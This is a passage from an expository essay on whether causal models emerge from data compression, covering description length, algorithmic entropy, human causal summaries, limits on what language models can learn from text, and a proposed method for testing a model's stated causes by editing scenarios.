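The 30 numbers also fit chance fluctuations in each town a little better, which saves about 13 bits on average. The description using the causal order is still clearly shorter, but the difference is small compared with the data, which take about 11,000 bits if smoking rates are spread evenly between 10% and 50%. A program that counted only the bits needed for the data, and not those for the model, would score the 30 numbers as slightly better.

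Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) prove the general result behind this example in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*. If X causes Y, and either P(X) or P(Y | X) changes between settings, then both P(Y) and P(X | Y) change, unless the changes cancel exactly. If the danger of smoking varied between towns and the smoking rate didn't, the causal order would need 21 numbers and the reverse order 30.

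The proof assumes that there are no hidden confounders within any setting, that the settings share a causal graph and differ only in the strength or form of its arrows, and that only some of the mechanisms change between settings. If the smoking rate and the danger of smoking both varied from town to town, each order would need 30 numbers and the advantage would disappear.

### Independence of state and law

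A town's smoking rate can change without affecting how dangerous smoking is. Janzing and colleagues trace this kind of separateness to physics. Their measure of information is K(s), the length of the shortest computer program that prints a string s. Two strings are algorithmically independent if knowing one doesn't shorten the description of the other by more than a small fixed amount. No program can compute K in general, so work such as *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) uses minimum description length as a practical substitute.

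The postulate of Janzing and colleagues is that the initial state of a system is algorithmically independent of the law that governs it, provided that whoever or whatever prepared the state did so without knowledge of the law. Let s be the initial state and D a reversible law, which turns s into the final state D(s). Then, apart from the fixed overhead,

K(s) = K(s | D) = K(D(s) | D) ≤ K(D(s))

By the postulate, knowing the law doesn't shorten the description of the initial state. Anyone who knows a reversible law can compute either state from the other, so given the law, the two states are equally complex. Extra information never makes a description longer, so the final state is at least as complex without the law as with it. The final state is therefore at least as complex as the initial one. If we treat K as the entropy of a state, entropy doesn't decrease.

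If the particles of a gas on a 100-by-100 grid fill a 10-by-20 block of cells in one corner, describing their arrangement takes about 8 bits for the size of the block, plus a little overhead. Describing a thoroughly mixed gas can take up to 10,000 bits, one for each cell. A law that drove this mixed gas into the corner would have to fit its particular arrangement, so the law and the arrangement would share information, which the postulate forbids.

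The theorem doesn't explain why we see entropy rise. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, points out that algorithmic entropy changes extremely slowly when a simple reversible law acts repeatedly, because one can compute any later state from the initial state, the law and the number of steps. Only an observer with an incomplete view, such as one with limited precision, sees substantial increases. So this argument, like the arguments from physics, needs some form of coarse-graining.

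The postulate is broader than the Past Hypothesis in one way, since it covers any initial state independent of the law, and a simple state is a special case. But it applies to initial but not final states, so it too assumes an asymmetry at the beginning.

Janzing and colleagues extend this to cause and effect by considering many copies of a system, each with its own surroundings. The initial states of the copies give the distribution of the cause. The law and the surroundings give the probability of each final state for a given initial state, which is the distribution of the effect given the cause. If the initial states are independent of the law and the surroundings, these two distributions are also independent.

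The ten towns fit this pattern. You can't tell how dangerous smoking is from a town's smoking rate, but its cancer rate helps you estimate what share of people with cancer smoke. That share is 53% where the cancer rate is 3.8%, and 91% where it is 11%.

In another example, particles fly straight at an uneven wall and bounce back. Each crosses a line in front of the wall at position x on the way in and position y on the way out. Only the distribution of y contains information about the shape of the wall, which reveals that x came first. The bounce typically makes the positions less uniform, so their entropy falls, and an observer who knew only that entropy increases would get the order backwards.

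### Causal structure without known interventions

Perry and colleagues assume that a true causal graph exists and ask when data reveal it. In *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) drop most of the assumptions that make the graph recoverable. Their data come from several environments, but nobody knows what changed between them, or even which variable labels the environment. Any environment could have come from an intervention on every variable at once, so the data can't establish a true causal direction. They ask which program gives the shortest description of all the data.

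They define X as *algorithmically causing* Y if the chosen program contains a routine of the form "if X is such-and-such, then Y is such-and-such" and no routine in the opposite direction. For example, a program might store the rule that things on Earth fall with an acceleration of 9.8 m/s² and apply it to apples in Europe and iron balls in Asia. Gravity differs slightly between the two places, and whether to store one value or two depends on whether the better fit justifies the extra bits.

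Since no program can compute the shortest description in general, Wendong and colleagues minimise a computable upper bound on it, which depends on how the underlying machine stores models. If the machine writes out every distribution as a full table, all models have the same length, and only their fit to the data decides between them. This seriously limits the claim that causal structure emerges from compression, because it emerges only with a machine that gives models shorter descriptions when they reuse parts.

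Their experiments are small. In one, they generated ten environments with ten samples each. The distribution of X took two, four or seven different forms across the environments, while the relation of Y to X stayed fixed. Choosing the model by fit alone tended to find the true number of forms, but sometimes found too many. Minimising the total length favoured simpler models, though with seven forms the chosen model tended to use more of them as the number of samples grew. The experiment assumed that X causes Y, so it tested how compression counts mechanisms, not whether it finds the right causal direction.

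Wendong and colleagues place their framework on the level of association in Pearl's hierarchy and don't claim to have replaced his theory. They say that randomized experiments on the variables would be more convincing evidence. So even this careful account of causation as compression offers no guarantee about interventions.

None of their experiments tested their hypothesis about language models. A language model is finite and trains on a large part of the internet, so it has to compress. They suggest that if models keep improving with scale, a model "may have no choice but to learn (algorithmic) causality". They say it is an open question whether real language models store and reuse mechanisms.

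One of the argument's own examples shows a gap in it. Two programs give identical outputs in two contexts. One stores a single mechanism and calls it in both contexts, while the other does the whole calculation with one complicated network. Pre-training scores a model on its predictions, so both programs would get the same score. If training does favour reuse, the pressure must come from something else, such as the model's limited size. Counting parameters isn't enough to measure that pressure. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), a paper on neural networks, the extra code length grows roughly as λ log n, where λ measures a model's effective complexity and need not be half its number of parameters.

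### How people shorten causal claims

People also compress causal information. We say that smoking causes cancer and leave out the number of cigarettes. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, studied how people decide what to leave out, in six experiments with 2,364 participants. They measured how much someone learns about an effect E from interventions on its causes C:

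CMI(C, E) = Σ q(c) P(e | do(c)) log₂ [P(e | do(c)) / P(e)]

The sum runs over all values of the causes and the effect, and q(c) is the share of interventions that set the causes to c. Merging some values of the causes or leaving a cause out makes a claim shorter, and the information lost is the resulting drop in the sum. Because the formula uses do(c), the information kept or lost is about interventions.

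In the first experiment, 450 people read about controlled experiments on a fictional insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, 70% of larvae in warm, dry tanks developed blue wings, compared with 1% in cold tanks. The percentage for warm, humid tanks varied between participants. Each participant then rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, such as that a warm tank causes blue wings, or that a warm, humid tank does.

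| Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | Information lost by omitting humidity | Participants who rated the shorter claim higher |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 36% |
| 85% | 0.01 bits | 21% |
| 98% | 0.06 bits | 10% |

When humidity made no difference, the shorter claim got the higher average rating, though most participants didn't rate it strictly higher. In a second experiment, participants saw the shorter claim on its own first, in case people had rated it lower because it seemed redundant. The share who rated the shorter claim higher fell from 39% to 10% and then 2% as the information loss rose from zero to 0.04 and then 0.11 bits.

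Which causal claim people prefer also depends on what they need the information for. In an experiment reported in an earlier draft of the paper, Kinney and Lombrozo asked participants to stock a pharmacy with headache medicines. One type of a drug helped 70% of patients and another helped more than 80%. When the manager wanted medicines that helped at least half of patients, the type made no difference to the decision, and people rated the general claim about the drug about as highly as the specific one. When the threshold was 80%, they preferred the specific claim. More than half the recruits failed the comprehension checks, but including them gave similar results overall.

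These judgments might reflect only what people think is polite or useful to say. So in another experiment, 202 people played a game in which they could buy a note card for their own later use. One card said that mushrooms were stronger remedies than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. People bought the detailed card less often when it cost more, and more often when the short card would lose more information. A second version of the game confirmed the effect of price but found no significant effect of how much information the short card lost.

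In the experiments, participants saw the results of interventions and were asked how to summarise them. The experiments show that a causal claim can be a compression and still be about interventions, but not that people find causes by compressing correlations. They also concern general claims, and Kinney and Lombrozo cite earlier work in which people explaining a particular event preferred concrete detail even when it didn't help to predict the outcome.

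A compressed causal claim can still mislead about a particular case. If warm, humid tanks produce blue wings 85% of the time and warm, dry ones 70%, a claim about warm tanks in general would put the rate at 77.5% only if half of them were humid. Someone who keeps every warm tank humid should expect 85%.

### When the shortest description predicts interventions

Suppose an eleventh town, where 30% of people smoke, bans smoking and enforces the ban perfectly. In the causal description of the first ten towns, we set the smoking rate to zero and keep the two cancer risks, which predicts that the cancer rate will eventually fall to 2%. If we read the reverse description as causal, smoking is an effect of cancer, so banning it leaves the cancer rate at 7.4%. The causal description, which was the shorter one for the first ten towns, gives the right answer for the eleventh. Like the differences between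 the towns, the ban changes one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged.

Comparing varied settings can even reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. Suppose the ten towns kept records of breath and cancer but not of smoking. With an arrow from breath to cancer, or from cancer to breath, the description needs 30 numbers. With an unrecorded common cause, it needs only 14: the frequency of that cause in each town, plus two probabilities each for breath and cancer. The shortest description therefore implies, correctly, that mouthwash won't prevent cancer. A program that allowed arrows only between recorded variables would have to choose between two wrong graphs.

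Compressing data and capturing what interventions would do are alternatives only when the data come from a single, unchanging setting. In that case, a causal model with an arrow pointing the wrong way describes the data in as few bits as the correct model. When a few mechanisms change between settings and the rest stay fixed, the wrong model makes the description longer. If every mechanism changes in every setting, each setting is in effect a separate dataset, and description length again doesn't identify the arrow's direction.

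Preferring the arrow from smoking to cancer still assumes that mechanisms change separately. If cancer caused smoking, ten pairs of coordinated changes could produce the same figures, and only an actual intervention would reveal them. Even so, the strong form fails, because a description that correctly predicts the effect of a smoking ban in a new town is more than a summary of correlations.

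## What a system trained on text can learn about interventions

The data from the ten towns showed the direction of causation between smoking and cancer because the towns differed in a convenient way. Without such help, observation settles little. The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, states that for almost all structural causal models, perfect knowledge of the observational data does not determine the answers to interventional questions. Nor do the results of all interventions determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

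### How much observation leaves open

Suppose we know how often smoker's breath and cancer occur together but nothing about smoking. Of every 1,000 people, 690 don't have smoker's breath, and 24.6 of those get cancer. If everyone uses the perfect mouthwash, nothing changes for these 690. The other 310 lose their smoker's breath, and the data don't show how many of them would then get cancer. It could be none or all of them, so the cancer rate under the mouthwash could be anything from 2.5% to 33.5%. For each value in that range, some causal model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, so studying more people would not narrow the range.

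Here, "almost all" means that a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives a stronger result for the step from observation to intervention: without causal assumptions, the observed distribution *never* determines the effects of every intervention. A complete record of one case doesn't determine them either. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) points out that two deterministic models can agree on a whole history and still disagree about what an intervention would do.

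The missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs families of models with n variables in which a constant-length description is enough to answer the observational questions, but answering the interventional ones takes on the order of n² bits. The number of possible arrows among n variables grows at the same rate. A program could compress such data perfectly and learn almost nothing about interventions. These are worst cases, so they limit what predictive training can guarantee but are weak evidence of what it usually achieves.

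### Observing text and observing patients

The theorem concerns records in which no one intervened on any variable. Text also includes reports of experiments, as Pearl came to accept, along with instructions and causal statements. A repair manual lists actions with their expected results, and the sentence "smoker's breath doesn't cause cancer" states a causal assumption directly.

A language model still receives all this passively, and at one level the theorem does apply to it. The words it is trained on don't by themselves determine how people would have written if someone had altered what they read. But users rarely ask about that. They ask about subjects such as cancer, and a sentence reporting a cancer experiment can answer a question about what an intervention would do.

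*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) defines this loophole formally. It calls one causal model "meta" with respect to another if observations of the first can be used to answer interventional questions about the second. Its example is that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, a fair coin flip makes each country rich or poor. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a second fair coin lands heads, and has many laureates if a third does. A poor country never eats a lot of chocolate or has many laureates.

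Suppose a quarter of all countries have many laureates, but half of the chocolate-eating countries do, because those countries are all rich. If every country had to eat chocolate, the overall share would stay at a quarter. We can't learn this from tables of chocolate consumption and laureates, but we can learn it from a drawing of the causal graph, which has no arrow from chocolate to laureates. Someone can therefore learn the answer to an interventional question just by observing the drawing.

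### Are language models causal parrots?

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, its training data contained the fact, and giving that fact as the answer minimised its training error. If they are right, the model is repeating correlations between causal questions and causal facts. They write that we "cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess."

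They say a proof would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the text, show that those facts are the best answers under the training objective, and show that models give those answers. They tested only the last part because they consider the first two infeasible or extremely hard.

The paper "Causal Parrots" first tested GPT-3 and two other models of its time, Luminous and OPT, and later added GPT-4. In one test, the prompt stated a chain (A causes B, B causes C) and asked whether A causes C. On 20 such questions, GPT-3 scored 45%, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%, although answering yes every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but an earlier version of the paper was already online when OpenAI trained it, so its training data may have included the questions. Another set included six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3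 and OPT got none right, Luminous got three, and GPT-4 got all six.

No training text had recorded what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 must have applied some rule to new terms. The rule may itself be a familiar pattern of words, but it goes beyond a list of stored facts. But GPT-4 did about as badly as GPT-3 at reconstructing known causal graphs for real topics, such as health and driving. GPT-3's graphs also changed when the researchers merely reworded the question.

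This mixed record fits the conjecture, but almost any record would, because a right answer counts as a fact that the model memorised and a wrong one as a fact that it missed. Zečević and colleagues accept that they have no definitive answer. They also list the causal hierarchy theorem among their reasons for thinking that language models are not causal. This is odd, because their own definition of a meta model explains how training on text avoids the theorem's limit.

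The word "parrot" can mislead even if the conjecture is true, because a model that repeats what it has read can still give answers that depend on the results of interventions. Suppose a model has memorised the report of a trial in which mouthwash left the cancer rate unchanged. If the trial had come out differently, the report and the model's answer would have been different too. The answer depends on the trial through other people's testimony, which is also how most of us know that smoking causes cancer. The formal part of the paper allows for this, since it counts a model as causal with respect to a question if the model has the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from.

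In the parrot argument, the correlations are between sentences, and some of those sentences report what interventions do. The argument therefore doesn't support the view that causal explanations only compress correlations between things like breath and cancer. Its real claim is that a parrot can't answer a question that nobody has written about.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

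Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their premise was that passive data can include the results of other people's experiments.

The simplest artificial world had five variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph in each episode. An expert program set each variable in turn and measured the effect on the others. It then chose the action that would raise a given target variable the most. A system built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learned to imitate recordings of the expert. In the recorded worlds, D never affected E, even indirectly.

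The researchers then let the system act in worlds where D was the most important influence on E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its actions matched the best ones more closely than they matched those of any of four simpler strategies, two of which relied purely on correlations. The system had learned how to find out which variables affect which, rather than memorising the answers, which would have led it to ignore D. Follow-up tests showed that it needed to intervene in the new world to do this, not just watch.

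Another experiment shows that language can supply an assumption missing from a system's observations. Systems had to pick up objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. During training, the rewarded object was always the odd one out in all three features, so the systems couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some systems also learned to predict sentences that explained the reward by shape, and others learned to predict sentences that explained it by another feature. When the researchers later separated the three features, each system chose objects by the feature in its sentences.

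Finally, the researchers gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on next-word prediction. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. When the third feature mattered instead, Chinchilla could find the right answer by experimenting, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well on the two familiar features, so the prompt was favourable.

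Chinchilla is now outdated, and its score is not evidence about current models. The experiment is still useful as a counterexample to the claim that passive training rules out any causal generalisation. But the counterexample is narrow, because Lampinen and colleagues studied systems that could act before answering, in small worlds with few possible experiments. A chatbot that explains a patient's illness without running any test has to rely on what it has already read.

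### Counterfactuals in a small transformer

The counterfactual steps used for the firing squad also work with numbers. Suppose y = 2x + u, where u is a random term that varies from case to case and averages zero. In one case, x was 3 and y was 7. To find what y would have been with x = 5, we work out that u was 7 − 6 = 1 in this case. We keep that u and change x, which gives 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. For a new case with x = 5, where u is unknown, the best guess would be 10.

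Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks from scratch on problems of this kind. Each prompt gave a series of (x, y) pairs that followed one rule, an index pointing to one of the pairs, and a new value of x. The slope varied between prompts, so the network had to estimate it as well as the chance term. If β is the slope and x′ the new value, the right answer is

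y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

A 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer came close to the best possible accuracy, and three older kinds of network also learned the task. Attention layers let a transformer copy information from earlier in its prompt, and a version without them did no better than guessing the average. Deeper networks did better, as did those trained on a wider variety of rules. Some networks also learned to continue an altered history of predators and prey, carrying over the random disturbances from the original.

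The experiment shows that a transformer can carry out the steps of a counterfactual calculation. It doesn't show whether ordinary training on text teaches those steps, because these networks were trained directly on correct counterfactual answers. The task also leaves out confounding, which is the hardest part. No confounder connects x to the chance term, so the observed slope is the same as the slope one would get by setting x. A network could therefore do this task perfectly and still mistake a confounded correlation for a causal effect.

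### Predicting orbits without the force law

The training data in these experiments contained interventions or counterfactual answers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer without either, using the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The model, which had 109 million parameters, predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

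Kepler could also predict orbits. With Newton's law of gravitation, one can also work out what would happen if the masses or distances were different. To test whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using a small number of correct examples. Those should have been enough if it had used the law to predict orbits, but its force predictions for our solar system were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best fitted its predicted forces in each of five samples of other systems, and got five different, nonsensical formulas. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison method given the true positions, velocities and masses led to Newton's law every time.

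One difficulty for such a test is that a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so observing the orbit would not reveal the force on the planet. To allow for this in the search for formulas, the researchers included two correct forces from every test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out.

They also ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values for each system, but was not told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The training data of all three models surely included Newton's law many times, so being able to state a law does not ensure that a model will use it when the prompt doesn't name it.

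*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the transformer's failure to two design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. They also gave the network a long history of positions for each prediction. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to stabilise the predictions, and varied the length of the history.

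| Positions the network could see | Fit between its internal states and the force | Fit between its internal states and the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network seems to have fitted an ellipse to past positions and continued the curve when it had a long history, but to have computed a force when it had only two positions. These measurements show which quantities can be read off the network's internal states, but not whether the network uses them. Still, they suggest that the same kind of data can lead to either description, depending on the design.

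The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, because a fitted ellipse is less affected by noise. But if a passing star nudged the planet, the old ellipse would be wrong, whereas the force law would still hold. Better prediction therefore came with the description that would be less useful after an intervention. Neither team tested such a nudge, and the networks weren't trained on text, so the result doesn't apply directly to language models. It does illustrate the limit that the causal hierarchy theorem places on training on observations alone.

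### What good decisions reveal

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions after a wide range of interventions. They measure a decision by its regret, the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

Suppose an agent can either take a sure $1 or bet on a randomly chosen person and win $10 if that person gets cancer. It should bet whenever the risk is above 10%. Now tell the agent that a decree has made everyone smoke, but that with probability q a new vaccine has prevented all cancer. The risk is 0.20 × (1 − q), so an ideal agent bets when q is below 0.5 and takes the dollar when q is above it. An onlooker who knows nothing about cancer can raise q gradually, note where the agent switches, and calculate the risk if everyone smokes:

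0.10 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.20

The same method reveals when an agent mistakes correlation for cause. If everyone now uses the perfect mouthwash, and a poison gives everybody cancer with probability q, an ideal agent starts to bet when q reaches 0.028. An agent that believes bad breath causes cancer expects a cancer risk of 3.6% without the poison instead of 7.4%, so it waits until q reaches 0.067 and loses money when q is between those two values.

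Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, the switching points together determine the causal graph and all its probabilities, at least for the variables that affect the payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than ideal, the onlooker recovers only an approximate model. An agent with a regret of up to 10 cents in the smoking bet might switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, so the onlooker's estimate of the smoker's risk would lie between 18% and 22%. Weak arrows may also be missing from the recovered graph.

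This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observations almost never determine the effects of interventions. The result starts instead from good decisions under every intervention, which almost always determine those effects because they already contain a great deal of interventional knowledge. It therefore doesn't explain how an agent could acquire that knowledge, and Richens and Everitt note that no training will produce a causal model that the training data leave undetermined.

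The premise is also demanding, because the agent has to do well after interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as placing a bet, so it doesn't apply to treating a patient.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the approach to agents that act on their surroundings. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as n steps, and its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An onlooker can then recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with

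|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. The bound shrinks as goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does reasonably well at very long tasks. The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results can't be used to bound the probabilities usefully, because the agent can know which action is best without knowing how likely any action is to work. The proof assumes a finite, fully observable environment with fixed rules.

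Neither theorem constrains what a language model writes when someone asks it for an explanation. In both, the onlooker reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices across many situations, not from anything the agent writes about causes. The proofs would still hold for an agent that placed every bet correctly but wrote "bad breath causes cancer" whenever anyone asked.

Richens and colleagues give a reason to expect causal knowledge somewhere in a highly capable agent, but whether its explanations draw on that knowledge has to be tested separately. Treating explanations as the agent's decisions and rewarding correct ones would not close this gap. The theorem requires low regret, which here would mean explanations that are already correct, or nearly so, after every intervention, so applying it would assume what we want to find out.

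### Four predictions

The theory thus allows either answer. Text contains enough information about interventions for a model to learn from, but the model may not use it in its explanations. The strong form of the emergent-causality view, on which causal stories merely compress correlations, implies three predictions that can be tested on a language model, and the argument from a low-entropy past implies a fourth.

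1. A model that only compresses correlations will answer alike whether a fact is observed or set. A summary of which things occur together has a single number for smoker's breath and cancer, so the model will put a stranger's risk at 16% even if the breath came from a lozenge, when the right answer is 7.4%.

2. It will fail when familiar wording is removed. If we keep the numbers and the causal graph but replace smoking, breath and cancer with invented words, every interventional answer stays the same. A model that depends on the usual associations of "smoking" will lose its footing. So will a causal parrot, which has memorised correct reports about smoking, and for that reason the observe/set pairs are most informative when the wording is unfamiliar too.

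3. It will reproduce outcomes better than effects. Suppose that in a trial 20% of the untreated patients relapse and 18% of the treated ones do. A model that knows how often such patients relapse may predict 19% for both groups. It is then only one percentage point off on each outcome, but it has missed the treatment effect entirely. Small differences are hard for anyone to predict, so a fair test needs some other forecaster for comparison.

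4. If causal direction depends on a low-entropy past, causal claims will fail where there is no entropy gradient. In Rovelli's collision of two stones, for example, a claim that influence ran only from earlier to later has nothing in the physics to make it true. Nearly all text describes a world of rising entropy, so a language model may well make the claim anyway.

The careful form of the view makes only the fourth prediction, since its defenders accept that observing a variable really differs from setting it wherever entropy is rising. Their argument is about where that difference comes from, and has no bearing on whether a particular model has learned it. A language model that failed the first three tests would be a poor guide to interventions, but its failure would not support Albert, Loewer or Rovelli. Passing all three would count against the strong form of the view but would not affect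 the physics.

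## Testing a stated cause by changing the scenario

To test whether a model distinguishes observing a fact from setting it, we need a scenario where the two lead to different predictions. Suppose burglars break into a warehouse on 100 of every 1,000 nights. The alarm rings on 90 of those nights and on no others. When it rings, a guard comes and the burglars flee with nothing. On the other 10 break-in nights, the alarm fails and they take the stock. Last night they broke in, the alarm rang, and the burglars took nothing. When we ask a language model why the stock is still there, it replies that the alarm brought the guard in time.

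### The steps of the test

1. Describe the warehouse and last night's events, ask why the stock is safe, and record the causes that the model names.
2. Write down the dependences that the explanation implies. Here the guard's arrival depends on the alarm and the safety of the stock depends on the guard. The burglars' visit depends on neither.
3. Change the cited cause in the description and leave the rest alone.
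4. Ask for the outcome in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains the changed scenario but not the explanation.
5. Compare the answer with the dependences on the list, and separately with the outcome that follows from the rules of the scenario.

We write the list before asking for the outcome because a vague explanation can fit almost any answer in hindsight. We ask in a fresh context because a model that can still see its explanation may produce a matching answer just by continuing from it.

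Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run per prompt isn't enough. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that to find what a model might have answered to a different prompt, we can simply run it on that prompt. If it gave answer y to prompt x, the probability that it would have given answer y\* to prompt x\* is

P\*(y\* | x, y, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

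The original answer drops out, and we estimate the right-hand side by running the changed prompt many times. Suppose a model answers "the stock is gone" in 60% of runs before a change and 70% after it. If we ran each prompt once, the two answers would differ 46% of the time, although the change raised the probability by only 10 points. Some other methods favour new answers that resemble the old one. Beckers points out that this is unhelpful when we want to find changes that make a large difference.

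### Learning a fact and bringing it about

The test has to change the cited cause in two versions of the scenario, one where the change is observed and one where someone makes it. Both versions describe the warehouse in general and leave out what happened last night. In the first, we learn that the alarm was silent on a certain night. In the second, the alarm was silent because someone had disconnected it. Both end with the question of how likely it is that the stock is gone.

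The alarm is silent on 910 of every 1,000 nights, and the stock is stolen on 10 of those nights, so if we only observe that the alarm is silent, the risk of theft is 1.1%. If someone disconnects the alarm, burglars still come on 10% of nights and no guard interrupts them, so the risk is 10%.

If the model says in the set version that disconnecting the alarm makes theft more likely, we can't tell from that answer alone whether it worked out the effect or relied on the association in the record, where every theft followed a silent alarm. We need its answers to both versions to distinguish these possibilities.

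| How the model arrives at its answers | We learn the alarm was silent | Someone had disconnected the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| It distinguishes observing from setting | 1.1% | 10% |
| It uses only the recorded frequencies | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| It treats every silent alarm as disconnected | 10% | 10% |
| It ignores the change and gives the overall rate | 1% | 1% |

Only the model in the top row gives two clearly different answers. The model in the third row gets the set version exactly right, so it would pass a test that left out the observed version.

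The word "disconnected" also causes a problem, because burglars disconnect alarms. If burglars were responsible half the time, the risk of burglary on such a night would be about 55%, and a marking scheme that expected 10% would penalise a sensible answer. The scenario should therefore give the silence a cause unrelated to burglary. For example, the owner might toss a coin each afternoon to decide whether to switch the alarm off for maintenance. Ismael used the same device for the pianist's choice of ending.

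Researchers who use language models to simulate human participants face the same problem. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) found that changing one variable in a prompt can shift unstated variables that the researcher meant to hold constant. When the prompt specified those variables, the simulated people gave the stated details too much weight. Telling the model how the randomization worked was more promising. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) describes a simulated hiring manager who probably infers something about applicants from the wage they ask for, and argues that human subjects may do the same.

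### Changing a text and changing the world

The sentence about a coin toss changes only the text the model reads, and no real alarm is involved. Zhao and colleagues use "intervention" in this textual sense for such tasks and distinguish it from manipulating the process that generates the data. The right answer is 10% because the scenario's writer fixed the number of burglaries and decided that the guard comes only when the alarm rings.

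A model that answers 10% has therefore worked out the consequences of the rules it read, but it may still be wrong about real alarms. Burglars might look for warehouses with disconnected alarms and target them more often, which would make the true effect of disconnecting one larger. Only an experiment on real warehouses could show whether this happens.

Editing the scenario is still a real intervention on the model, because the tester completely controls the model's input. The same method can therefore check a model's explanation of its own answers.

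### Three controls

A model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to causation. One control is to paraphrase the scenario without changing its meaning. *CLEAR* (2024), which tests how well models understand causal graphs, cites several studies in which rewording a graph problem significantly changed performance. If rewording alone often changes the predicted outcome, a different outcome after editing the stated cause is weak evidence that the prediction depends on that cause.

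Another control changes something that accompanies the cause but has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a red lamp lights up exactly when the alarm rings, but the guard responds only to an automatic phone call. Removing the bulb would not change the guard's response.

Suppose that in each of 100 invented scenarios we separately change the cause the model cited and a factor that accompanies it but isn't a cause. Changing the cited cause reverses the model's predicted outcome in 80 scenarios, and changing the other factor reverses it in 60. Most of the 80 reversals could come from a tendency to predict a new outcome whenever a prompt mentions a change, since changes in stories usually lead to new endings. Only the 20-point difference is evidence that the model treats the cause differently from the other factor.

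The 20-point difference is also uncertain. With 100 scenarios, the 95% margin of error is between 8 and 15 points either way, depending on how much the two sets of reversals overlap. With 25 scenarios, it would be between 16 and 29 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Recording the results for each scenario helps, because the totals show only that between 20 and 40 scenarios reversed for the cause but not for the non-cause.

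*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) evaluates individual cases because a model can correctly estimate how often a cause was necessary and still be wrong about which cases it was necessary in. For each case, the paper checks whether the model's factual and counterfactual answers together imply that the cause was necessary, then counts how often that implication is wrong.

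The remaining control adds a backup cause. In this version, the warehouse has a neighbour who phones the guard whenever she hears glass break but no alarm. Last night the alarm rang, so she went back to sleep, and the alarm brought the guard. If someone had disconnected the alarm, she would have phoned the guard and the stock would still be safe. A good answer names the alarm as the cause but predicts that the stock would have been safe without it. A model that has learned to remove the effect whenever we remove the cause will do perfectly on simple scenarios but fail on this one. If the neighbour is also away, disconnecting the alarm does lead to the loss of the stock.

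### When the past changes too

Suppose we leave out the electrical details and ask whether the stock would be gone if the alarm had been silent last night. Many people would say yes. But someone could reasonably say no, because the alarm usually rings when burglars come, so a silent alarm would probably have meant no burglars came. This answer is a backtracking counterfactual, which revises the past to fit the change.

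von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, present the choice as a dilemma. In a deterministic world, the laws and the starting conditions together fix everything that happens. For the alarm to have been silent, either a law must have failed or something earlier must have been different. The philosopher David Lewis chose the failure of a law, a "small miracle" that cuts an event off from its causes and leaves the past as it was. Pearl replaced the miracle with an edit to one equation. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and alters the starting conditions, preferably as little as possible.

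The example has three quantities. X is random, Y is X plus a chance term, and Z is X plus Y plus another chance term. In one case X was 1, Y was 2 and Z was 2, so the chance terms for Y and Z were 1 and −1. The question is what X and Z would have been if Y had been 3.

| How Y comes to be 3 | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
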